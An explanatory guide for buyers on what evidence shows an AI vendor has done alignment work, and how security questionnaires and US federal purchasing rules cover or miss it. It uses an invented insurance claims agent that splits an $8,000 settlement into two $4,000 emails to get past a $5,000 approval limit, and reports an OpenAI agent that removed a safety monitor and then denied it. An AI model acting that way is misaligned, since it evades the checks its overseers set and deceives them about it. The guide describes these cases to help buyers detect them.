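# Procurement questions that reveal whether an AI vendor has done alignment work

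## What alignment work is and what traces of it a buyer can see

AI procurement covers choosing an AI system from an outside supplier, contracting for it and managing it in use. Buyers have long asked suppliers about price, reliability and data security. A newer question is whether the supplier has worked to make the system behave as intended. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as opening files, updating records and sending messages, with little human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output.

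Any vendor can say it has done alignment work. A vendor that has done it can usually also show evidence, so a buyer needs to know what that evidence looks like and which vendors could have it.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment in the usual way, as getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values, and names two conditions under which they fail to. The first is a badly specified objective, where someone scores the system on a proxy that doesn't fully capture the real goal. The second is a gap in information between the people and the system working for them. An agent that handles insurance claims can easily meet both conditions. Its makers may have scored it on claims closed per day, and it may have read forty pages of a file that no employee has opened.

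*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. It uses a separate term, control, for monitoring a finished system and intervening when needed. This distinction matters little to a buyer, who is concerned with how the product behaves in daily use, whichever method the vendor used. For a buyer, alignment work is therefore the training, testing and monitoring meant to make a model do what its developers and users intend, including when it acts unsupervised.

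### What security, privacy, bias and content checks miss

In an invented example, an insurer wants an agent to read claims and email claimants. The insurer's email system holds back any settlement offer above $5,000 until a claims adjuster approves it. The agent has instructions to clear the queue by six o'clock. It reaches a car claim worth $8,000, and no adjuster responds. The agent sends the claimant two offers of $4,000, one for the bodywork and one for the engine, and the system lets both through.

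Data security concerns whether outsiders can get at systems and records, and nobody broke in here because the agent used the account the insurer gave it. Privacy was protected because the claimant's details went only to the claimant. Bias testing compares how a system treats different groups of people, and this agent splits offers for everybody alike. A content filter scans text for material the vendor has forbidden, and it would find none in two polite, accurate emails. The product therefore passes all four checks even though it worked around the one restriction the insurer cared about. Real agents do similar things. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

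A limit per claim instead of per email would have blocked what this agent did, and the insurer should have one. But an agent could still pass the offer to a second agent to send, or record a telephone approval that never happened, and nobody will think of every such route in advance. Alignment work targets the general tendency to treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task.

Security problems and behaviour problems can overlap. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a claim form, and the agent follows them. This is both kinds of problem, and a vendor with good defences against it has done something useful. But those defences would not have affected the two offers of $4,000, because no outsider was involved.

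When asked how their AI behaves, vendors of business software tend to respond with security material. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building workflow agents. It has security and privacy certifications and has undergone a penetration test (a hired attempt to break in), but HubSpot doesn't provide the test's method or results. None of this is bad practice, but it doesn't show how the agents behave.

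### The traces that real work leaves

A company that works on alignment produces records for its own use, before any customer asks. A buyer can reasonably look for six of them. The first is a written statement of how the model should behave. Without one, nobody inside the company can settle whether a given action was a fault.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. The company published the first version in 2024. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced that it had reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The core of the document is the chain of command, a ranking that determines whose instruction the model follows when two conflict. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or companies building on the model can change.

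Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found an added note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which is close to the insurer's problem. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority down to one that a user can explicitly override. A buyer who cares about side effects would want to know whether the product's own instructions override it.

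A statement like this is a target, though, and OpenAI is open about that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document usually aims up to three months ahead of what the models do, and gives four reasons why the models fall short of it:

- Training lags behind changes to the text.
- Training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident.
- Training cannot cover every situation that real use throws up.
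- A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

The same post notes that the Spec covers the model and not the entire product. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduces a comparable document for that company's models, similarly cautions that their outputs might not always adhere to it. There is also not much of a standard for judging such documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers around the world have begun to publish them, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

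So a link to a model spec is weak evidence on its own. It is stronger when the vendor also shows the second trace, tests for misbehaviour and their results. With its March post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible with few examples, and charted how far successive models complied with each section. An evaluation here is a repeatable test with a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. A vendor that has both a statement of intended behaviour and dated scores against it has at least looked for gaps between how its models should behave and how they do.

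The other four traces are these:

- Red-team reports. Red-teaming means deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave, and a useful report records what they tried, what the system did and what the vendor then fixed.
- Releases that the vendor delayed or changed because of a finding. An email tool might stay switched off for three weeks, say, while engineers correct the way the agent picks recipients.
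- Monitoring records: logs of what the agent did, the alerts they raised, and who looked at them.
- Incident reviews, meaning written accounts of a failure in use, its cause and what the vendor altered afterwards.

The delayed release is probably the strongest evidence of the six, because the vendor had to give something up. It is also fairly easy to check, since other customers will remember when the feature arrived. The absence of a delay is much weaker evidence, because a small vendor may never have found a problem serious enough to hold up a release, and a vendor that has may not want to advertise it.

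Very little of this is public. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 25 had no published results from internal safety testing, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card (the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran before release) that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, while twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had hit a limit.

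These counts cover what vendors had published by the end of 2025, not everything they had done. The researchers therefore recorded "none found" separately from "none", which meant confirmed absence. A buyer can make the same distinction, but only by asking the vendor, which may well have results it will show to a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who can hold each trace

Whether a missing trace counts against a vendor depends on what the vendor makes. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes the AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into an application people can use. The developer is the company that trained the model, while an integrator sells a product built on another company's model. Either can be the vendor, the party that signs the contract with the buyer. Nearly all the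 agents in the Index run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a buyer of business software will mostly deal with integrators.

The insurer has three bids. Bidder A is a developer selling a claims agent that runs on a model it trained. Bidder B is a careful integrator that pays to use a developer's model. It has written its own instructions for handling claims and connected the model to email and a policy database. Bidder C is also an integrator, and much cheaper. Its product runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

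Bidder A can have all six traces, because it wrote down the intended behaviour, ran the training and can hold back a release. But it may lack evidence about the product, as opposed to the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the model can give buyers false assurance, because the planning, tools, memory and policies around the model also shape the behaviour that matters for safety. A could document its model at length without ever having tested what the product does when an adjuster fails to reply.

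Bidder B, by contrast, cannot produce training records or explain why the model tends to act as it does. It can have tested only what it added: its instructions, tools, monitoring, and any fine-tuning (further training on its own data). For those parts, B can hold every kind of trace, including a page or two on what the claims agent may and may not do. B must pass other questions to the developer and bring back either a reply or the developer's published documents. "We don't know, and this is what the developer told us" is a good answer from an integrator, and a better one than a confident account of how the model was trained, unless B can show where that account came from.

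Bidder C is less able to pass questions upstream. It may have no contract with the model's developer, which would then have no obligation to reply. The developer may have published test results, but they apply to the model as released and may no longer hold if C, or whoever C downloaded the model from, has modified it. The Singapore Consensus describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. Filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo. C does have the weights on its own machines, so lack of access would not explain a lack of test results. It can run any test as often as it likes and keep the same version for years, neither of which B can count on.

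The insurer itself will hold some of the evidence. Staufer and colleagues write that an agent deployed on a platform like Breeze is a joint product, since the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business that configures the agent cannot inspect the model underneath. The insurer chose the $5,000 limit and applied it to single emails, so no bidder could have tested that rule before the insurer told them about it.

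### Which question belongs to which stage

*Key questions to ask*, by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, groups questions for AI buyers by procurement stage and by the team best placed to raise them. Several are close to the subject of alignment, such as how to measure performance over time, how to respond to accidents and how to test options safely before the formal process starts. Most are for the buyer's own staff, and none is a request to the vendor for misbehaviour test results. The guidance is written mainly for custom systems, on the assumption that buying an off-the-shelf product is mostly a matter of licences and access, which suits a passive tool better than an agent with an email account.

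A purchase like the insurer's runs through six stages, and the requests fall among them roughly as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | The buyer reads public documents and talks to vendors, with no commitment | Who trained the model, whether a statement of intended behaviour exists, what test results are public |
| Request for proposals | The buyer issues written requirements and vendors bid | Dated test results and red-team reports, past incidents, how the vendor handles model changes |
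| Bid evaluation | The buyer scores the bids and follows up on gaps | Which results cover the product and which only the model, plus replies from upstream |
| Pilot | A few staff use the product on a limited set of cases | Access for the buyer's own tests, and logs of what the agent did |
| Contract | The parties fix their obligations | Duties to report incidents and give notice of model changes, and continued access for testing |
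| Renewal | The buyer decides whether to stay | New test results, reviews of any incidents, a list of what changed since signing |

The order follows from when each kind of evidence becomes available. Statements and past test results already exist when procurement begins, so the insurer can request them early and drop a bidder with little effort. Logs of the agent handling the insurer's own claims don't exist until the pilot, which is also the first chance to see how the agent handles an $8,000 claim without an adjuster. Promises about future incidents and model changes are worth little until they are in the contract.

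Renewal is the easiest stage to skip because the product is familiar by then. But bidder B's developer may have replaced the model twice in a year, and the results that won B the contract would then be for a model the insurer no longer uses.

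## What security questionnaires have taught about vendors' answers

Security teams were dealing with out-of-date answers from suppliers long before anyone sold AI agents. Their practice of assessing and monitoring the risks that suppliers bring to an organisation is called third-party risk management. The insurer almost certainly does some of this already, and its security team will want to put all three bidders through the usual procedure. The team should do so, but the procedure reveals little about how an agent behaves, and AI vendors' written answers tend to give the least detail about test results.

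### How a supplier check works

The buyer first ranks its suppliers by inherent risk, the damage each could do if it had no safeguards, and checks the riskier ones more thoroughly. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) is a guide to the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), one of the most widely used forms. It recommends a short version, SIG Lite, for lower-risk suppliers and the longer SIG Core for medium- to high-risk ones, which typically hold highly sensitive data or provide a service critical to the business. The supplier of a claims agent that reads policyholders' files and sends email would get SIG Core.

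The supplier then fills in the form and attaches whatever audit reports and certificates it has. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and related matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report describes those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a newer one for managing AI. Both ISO certificates concern how a company runs itself, so a company can earn an ISO 42001 certificate for a sound testing process even if one of its models does badly in the tests.

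Buyers give SOC 2 reports a lot of weight. EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education, publishes a questionnaire that universities send to suppliers. According to its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, most colleges and universities will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as a thorough and authoritative review. Sales literature is also welcome but doesn't replace the report.

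Next, someone at the buyer has to read the answers and follow up on gaps. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*, a help page for software that handles these forms, warns that the SIG templates come without correct answers, so each buyer must decide what counts as a good one.

Finally, the buyer repeats the check. EDUCAUSE tells suppliers to update their answers at least once a year. Universities could once look up completed forms in a shared index, but it closed in July 2025, and many of its forms had gone out of date. A yearly update is reasonable for a firewall policy but slow for bidder B's product, whose underlying model can change between updates.

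### What the main forms contain on AI

All the large questionnaires now have AI sections. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, the page for the current web edition, lists 21 risk domains, including artificial intelligence, and a price of $7,000 a year. The questions come with the licence. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025), which announced the 2026 edition, describes new references to ISO 42001 that cover data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. Their stated purpose is to assess suppliers' AI practices for fairness, transparency and accountability. The changes to the Lite version were small. LogicGate (2026), a maker of risk software, describes a few new questions, some rewording and new numbering.

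The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has gone further and published a whole questionnaire about AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It has 320 questions, tied to a matrix of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to the Alliance's own counts as reported in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A control objective is something a company ought to have in place, such as an audit policy. The Alliance's sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the form has a separate section where the vendor justifies its answers and provides evidence.

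That sample question is typical, and a vendor could answer it correctly without having tested anything. The controls behind it are more demanding. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year, with adversarial testing where applicable. When an audit finds a fault, the guidelines suggest model testing or red-teaming to confirm the repair. A company that followed them would have several documents the insurer would like to see, but it could still answer yes on the form without sending any of them unless the buyer insisted on the evidence section.

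A vendor earns Level 1 of STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, by completing the AI-CAIQ questionnaire about itself and submitting it to a registry, so the badge can rest on little more than the vendor's own answers.

The Alliance also plans an annex to the programme that comes closer to alignment, covering catastrophic risks such as loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour (Williams, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance launches AI risk initiative*). Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that pilot assessments begin in January 2027 and public registry entries follow in the second half of that year. Until then, buyers have to raise these subjects without the Alliance's help.

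EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* offers the universities' form, known as HECVAT, free to colleges and their suppliers. Version 4 appeared in February 2025. It includes AI questions written by community volunteers, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025) counts 321 questions, 32 of them on AI. SaltyCloud sells software for managing these assessments, but it probably knows the form well, since EDUCAUSE's *Get to Know the HECVAT Volunteers* lists one of its staff on the advisory committee.

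The AI questions are conditional. They open only if the vendor declares that its product uses AI or will within 12 months, so the buyer depends on that declaration being right. Several of the topics in SaltyCloud's summary bear on agents:

- whether the customer can switch AI features off quickly
- whether a person must approve sensitive or high-impact actions
- what limits apply to the tools the model can use
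- whether the logs of AI activity are detailed enough to investigate an incident

Vendors must give more detail if they answer yes, and explain what they do instead if they answer no. These are good questions, but the one about human approval would not have ruled out the claims agent that split its offer in two. The insurer had an approval step, and any bidder could truthfully have described it.

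HECVAT's older items show how security forms typically phrase their questions. The HEISC Shared Assessments Working Group's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the last short edition before version 4 absorbed it, includes "Do you have a formal incident response plan?" and "Do you have a documented change management process?" Another item, which begins "Will the institution be notified of major changes to your environment", covers only changes that could affect the institution's security.

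The table below compares the buyer's four requests with the published material on each form. The AI-CAIQ column is based on the audit controls, one of 18 domains, so the others may add to it.

| Request | SIG | AI-CAIQ (audit controls) | HECVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | An AI domain, with the questions under licence | Yearly independent assessment; model tests to confirm a repair | Questions on how the vendor validates the model; no request for results in SaltyCloud's summary |
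| Access for the buyer's own tests | No domain of its own | Independent assessors do the testing | None in SaltyCloud's summary |
| Incidents | A domain on cybersecurity incidents | A security incident can trigger a new assessment | Response plan and reporting (2024 edition); AI logs (version 4) |
| Model changes | No domain of its own | A new model deployment can trigger a new assessment | Notice of major changes that affect security (2024 edition) |

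Security questionnaires already cover incidents and changes, but their definitions are limited to security. Bidder B could promise notice of every change that affects the insurer's security, keep that promise, and still replace the model without telling the insurer, because a new model doesn't necessarily weaken security. Similarly, two polite emails to a claimant would not count as a cybersecurity incident.

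Questions about evaluation results and testing access are much less common in security questionnaires, partly because these forms are meant for yes-or-no facts that an auditor can check, such as whether a vendor encrypts stored data. A yes-or-no box can't record how often an AI system works around restrictions or under what conditions, for example "in 3 of 400 test claims, mostly when no adjuster replied".

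### Nearly every vendor claims perfect compliance

In 2020, the security ratings company RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk. Help Net Security's *The current state of third-party risk management* reports that 79% of their firms had a formal programme, and that 84% of those programmes used questionnaires. At 81% of the firms, at least three quarters of vendors claimed perfect compliance with the firm's security requirements. Only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors were meeting those requirements.

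RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, so it had a reason to publish a result like this. The survey measured what buyers believed and didn't check any vendor, so low confidence isn't proof of false answers. But the 81% is a problem even if all those vendors told the truth, because buyers can't use the answers to choose between vendors when nearly everyone gives the top answer.

Limited staffing helps explain why so few buyers investigate further. The programmes surveyed typically had one full-time employee for every 50 vendors, or about a week per vendor per year, and 57% of respondents said staffing regularly limited what they could do.

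### What 39 completed AI fact sheets contained

Newer evidence covers AI vendors in particular and comes from researchers with no rival product to sell. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The researchers read 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

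Two researchers scored each answer on the sheets separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The rubric gives 1 point for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive. The researchers also read related answers together. For evaluation, they read the vendor's replies about its own performance measurements and about independent evaluations, so a vendor could put the substance in either box without losing marks.

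Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on evaluation, and the same number did on training data. In a separate count of performance results, 21 sheets had none, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number for it.

The vendors that did give numbers often left out what a reader needs to interpret them. One sheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Kuehnert and colleagues treat an evaluation as a dataset plus a metric, and this answer has only the metric. A buyer can't tell which questions the testers used, who marked the replies, or whether the wrong 10% were harmless. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so nobody could use them to compare two products. Another vendor answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction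 in report-writing time". That might be true and matter a great deal to a customer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are right.

Answers on training data were similarly vague. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". A better sheet, which scored 2, at least listed public government webpages as the training data for a residents' chatbot. When invited to share their responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the box blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

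The researchers caution that the sheets were voluntary and mostly effectively public, which probably made vendors say less than they would in a confidential bid. They also note, however, that every vendor in the sample had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and those that stayed away might disclose even less. The questions cover accuracy, data and governance, so a vendor whose agent works around restrictions could still answer them all well. But accuracy is about the easiest thing to report. If more than half of vendors gave no performance number when directly asked for one on a form, a buyer shouldn't count on them to volunteer how often their agents misbehave.

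### Why the numbers were missing

Kuehnert and colleagues don't treat those blanks as proof that the vendors had done no testing, and they say they aren't accusing anyone of bad faith. The vendors they interviewed gave reasons for leaving answers blank that would also apply to a company with excellent test results.

One reason vendors gave incomplete answers was public records law. Anything a vendor writes to an American public agency may become available on request, and one interviewee worried that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". This worried small firms without legal staff the most. Another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors had built on another company's model, so they didn't have the information. Several interviewees suggested that the form should let them tick the name of a common model.

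Vendors faced less pressure to give detailed answers than one might think. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, which vendors understandably used to advertise their products. The coalition's reviewers check mainly that a sheet is complete, so a vague answer passes. Some buyers didn't want technical detail either. One agency employee didn't care how the AI worked and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

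The insurer can remove some of these obstacles. It's a private company, so bidders don't have to worry about public records requests, and a confidentiality agreement would address most of their concerns about competitors. Neither solves the upstream problem, but B can test its own claims agent. If B has signed a confidentiality agreement and still has no results for the product, commercial secrecy no longer explains much of the gap.

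Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, though they often fall short when a buyer relies on them alone to judge quality. A vague answer shows the buyer what to ask about next. One vendor wrote that poor operating conditions "totally depend on the use case", so the customer can describe its own case and request results for it. Another said it handled bias through a mandatory human review, so the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee recalled that a vendor had been more open because it knew the exercise "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

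This argument has less support than the scores do. It rests on interviews with people already engaged in the coalition, and the researchers didn't count how many vague answers turned into numbers after a second request. Their practical advice doesn't depend much on the argument, though. They recommend that the coalition not base any quality certification on the sheets alone, and they expect good oversight to also need independent audits, trial runs and system testing. A follow-up email takes little effort, so it is worth trying first.

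### When software drafts the answers

Vendors have always reused answers from one questionnaire to the next, and software now does much of the writing. Wolfia's *How to answer a SIG questionnaire without a GRC team* (2026), a guide for small companies with no governance, risk and compliance staff, estimates that AI can fill in around 70% of a SIG Lite on the first pass, and that one or two people with the source documents ready can finish the form in three to four hours. Wolfia markets tools for this, and its figures are inconsistent. The guide puts SIG Lite at roughly 170 questions, while Wolfia's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* (2026) had put it at 128 two months earlier. The estimates are still believable as rough figures, because most of the questions correspond to policies the vendor has already written down.

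Buyers are automating too. A ProcessUnity feature reads a supplier's policies and completed questionnaires and drafts answers to as many as 209 control questions for the buyer's analyst. EDUCAUSE (2026) scheduled an online session for 31 August 2026 on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and write follow-up questions. One model could write an answer and another assess it without anyone at either company giving the product much thought.

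An answer that software drafts from a vendor's policy can still be accurate if the policy is, but a well-written answer is now weaker evidence. A specific, fluent account of how a company tests its agents used to suggest that someone there knew about the testing and had spent an afternoon describing it. That was never strong evidence, and now a vendor that has done no testing can produce the same account in a minute. A vendor could also fake a dated test report that includes the failures, but that would be fraud, and few vendors will risk it for one contract. The insurer could ask for the name of the employee who checked the answers about behaviour, and then call that person.

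### What to borrow from security practice

Shared forms are the most obvious thing security buyers got right. A vendor can answer one standard set of questions and send it to hundreds of customers, which matters to small companies, and customers can compare vendors' answers directly. UMass, for example, asks its vendors to have a completed HECVAT ready before procurement begins. But a shared form doesn't cover details specific to one buyer, such as a $5,000 limit, so a buyer of an agent also needs a few questions of its own.

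The better forms also ask for evidence separately from the answer. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, sends its suppliers a *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) with boxes for yes, no and not applicable, and an instruction to indicate what evidence supports each response. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives two sample answers with every question, one too vague to evaluate and one specific enough, a technique that a later section covers. GovRAMP, a non-profit that runs a security programme for suppliers to American governments, suggests that buyers request documents the vendor may already maintain, such as a model card (a developer's short description of a model and its limits), instead of another form or alongside it. This advice has become more sensible as software has taken over the drafting, because if a tool can fill in 70% of a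 form from the vendor's existing files, the buyer might as well have those files.

The 2026 version of the Shared Assessments form, the SIG, also has a smaller feature worth copying, which lets users lock the responses once a questionnaire is complete. Both sides then have a fixed version to consult when the contract comes up for renewal, or when something has gone wrong and they remember the answers differently.

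Outside audits are the most valuable part of security vetting and the hardest to apply to alignment. An auditor who examines a company's access controls has an agreed standard and years of precedent. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a sign of sound basic practice, and that no comparable certification exists for how a model behaves. ISO 42001 is the nearest candidate. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared it with its own matrix of 247 controls and found a full match for 145, a partial match for 97 and none for five. ISO 42001 therefore provides good coverage of how a company manages AI, but a certificate doesn't show what tests of a particular model found.

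The insurer should therefore read the scope statement on each of bidder B's certificates and accept the certificate for what it covers. B's SOC 2 report might cover the servers that hold policyholders' data but leave out the claims agent, and its ISO 42001 certificate won't extend to the developer that trained the model. If the ISO 42001 certificate covers the agent, B must have a documented procedure for testing it. The insurer can request that procedure and the results from the last time B followed it.

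## What government buyers ask of AI vendors

Several governments have written rules on what an AI vendor must give a public buyer. These rules don't bind a private insurer, but the insurer can freely copy their wording, and a bidder that also sells to public agencies will already have produced some of the documents.

The most detailed texts here are American: two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money, and a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government. For the most part, the documents vendors must supply cover in detail who owns the data, where the model comes from and whether it is biased, but contain little about whether an agent behaves as intended. Agencies also have broad testing rights, which they could use to check behaviour.

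### M-25-22: agencies run their own tests

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out OMB's general rules for buying AI. The memorandum, M-25-22, is dated 3 April 2025 and applies to federal contracts that agencies advertised or renewed at least 180 days later, that is, from about the end of September 2025.

The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, components of national security systems, AI for most research, and AI that a contractor uses in its own work when the contract doesn't require it. It also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. To decide whether a product qualifies for this last exemption, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI.

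That last exclusion is easy to apply to spelling suggestions, one of the memorandum's own examples, but harder to apply to agents. Suppose an agency already uses an office suite, and the suite's maker adds an agent that can read files and send email. Because the suite is still widely available and has many other uses, the agency could conclude that M-25-22 doesn't cover it, even though the new agent can do everything the insurer's claims agent can. A private buyer would do better to choose which vendors to question by what their AI can do, which would include the maker of the office suite.

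Where M-25-22 applies, agencies should seek demonstrations during market research in conditions close to real use. When they compare proposals, they must test what the vendors are offering "to the greatest extent practicable", and they should consider building a test environment on their own networks. After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter.

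The memorandum is also fairly strict about how agencies test:

- The agency must use data it has defined itself, as similar as possible to the data in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it.
- The vendor must provide the access and time that the agency needs to finish.
- If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.
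- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it must not stop the agency from sharing the methods or results internally.

The insurer could adopt all four without much change. It might take 200 old claims, add ten in which no adjuster replies, and keep the whole set from bidders. If bidder B saw the ten cases in advance, it could adjust the agent's instructions until it handled them correctly, and the insurer would learn little about how the agent handles other such cases. The rule on reproducible results would also have excluded the fact sheet quoted earlier that offered only "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

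M-25-22 is much less specific about what to test for. Agencies must be able to evaluate "performance, risks, and effectiveness", which could include checking whether an agent works around an approval limit, but the memo doesn't mention that kind of check. It encourages agencies to make vendors monitor their systems and correct behaviour "defined as unacceptable". The agency has to write the definition, so this provision helps only if somebody there thinks of the problem before the contract is signed.

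The memorandum's duties also vary in strength. Agencies *must* include terms on data and intellectual property, and their processes should permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial AI without explicit consent. Agencies are only *encouraged* to require that a vendor meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. They should *consider* requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum contains no general requirement that vendors report incidents.

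OMB sets further requirements for what it calls high-impact AI, whose output is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, a person's access to insurance. An agent that settles claims for a public insurer might well qualify. The insurer's contract would then have to meet the minimum risk practices in a companion memorandum, M-25-21, and the insurer would need enough information from the vendor to complete an impact assessment. A private insurer has no such duty, but it could sensibly use the same definition to decide which purchases deserve the longer list of questions.

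### M-26-04: documents about bias

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set two "unbiased AI principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty (truth-seeking), and it should not manipulate its responses in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas (ideological neutrality).

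Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into purchasing rules in December of that year. Since then, agencies have had to request four things from any vendor that offers an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
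- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

Only the card is likely to contain evidence of alignment work. The memorandum describes it as a summary of training, known risks, mitigations and benchmark scores. If a developer reports misbehaviour tests in its card, the agency will receive the results even though it asked about bias. But the memorandum doesn't require the card to cover misbehaviour, and a card about the model contains little information about what an integrator has built on top of it.

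Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it. The list includes system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), the kinds of output that filters block, bias test results and methods, and scores for honesty and accuracy. The list includes red-teaming only as a way to protect against biased output. A vendor may also have to disclose any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

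Much of this would be useful to a buyer concerned with behaviour. For instance, Bidder B's system prompt would show whether anyone had told the claims agent what to do when an adjuster doesn't reply. But under the memorandum, agencies are to keep these extra requests directly relevant to the two principles, and the insurer's claims agent could satisfy both, since the two emails it sent were accurate and politically neutral.

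According to the memorandum, agencies often buy LLMs through resellers or as part of a larger product, and the information such a vendor can supply depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. An integrator can still describe its own additions, and the longer list has an entry for any filters, system prompts and fine-tuning that a vendor applied to somebody else's model. Bidder B and its developer divide the work in a similar way, so the insurer could reuse the entry almost unchanged.

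Under the OMB memorandum, agencies should also make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. DOE (2026), the Department of Energy's guidance to its purchasing staff, made compliance mandatory across the department, with its own documentation standards and contract safeguards. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

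### How the GSA clause changed between March and October

Both memoranda instruct agencies, which then have to write their own contract terms. GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, goes directly into contracts. (The GSAR is GSA's own set of purchasing regulations.)

GSA issued the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 in connection with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The draft would have required contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to include the clause in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. *AI for Government* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists new requirements on the sources of AI, intellectual property, data use, change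 management and performance. Vendors initially had two weeks to comment. After they objected, GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

The second draft followed on 17 June under a narrower title, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It applied where an LLM would process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several concessions to vendors, including a cap on what they would owe for decommissioning and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminated for cause. The June draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. That exemption could matter a lot for alignment evidence, since one vendor in the fact-sheet study had declined to describe its methods because "that's our edge".

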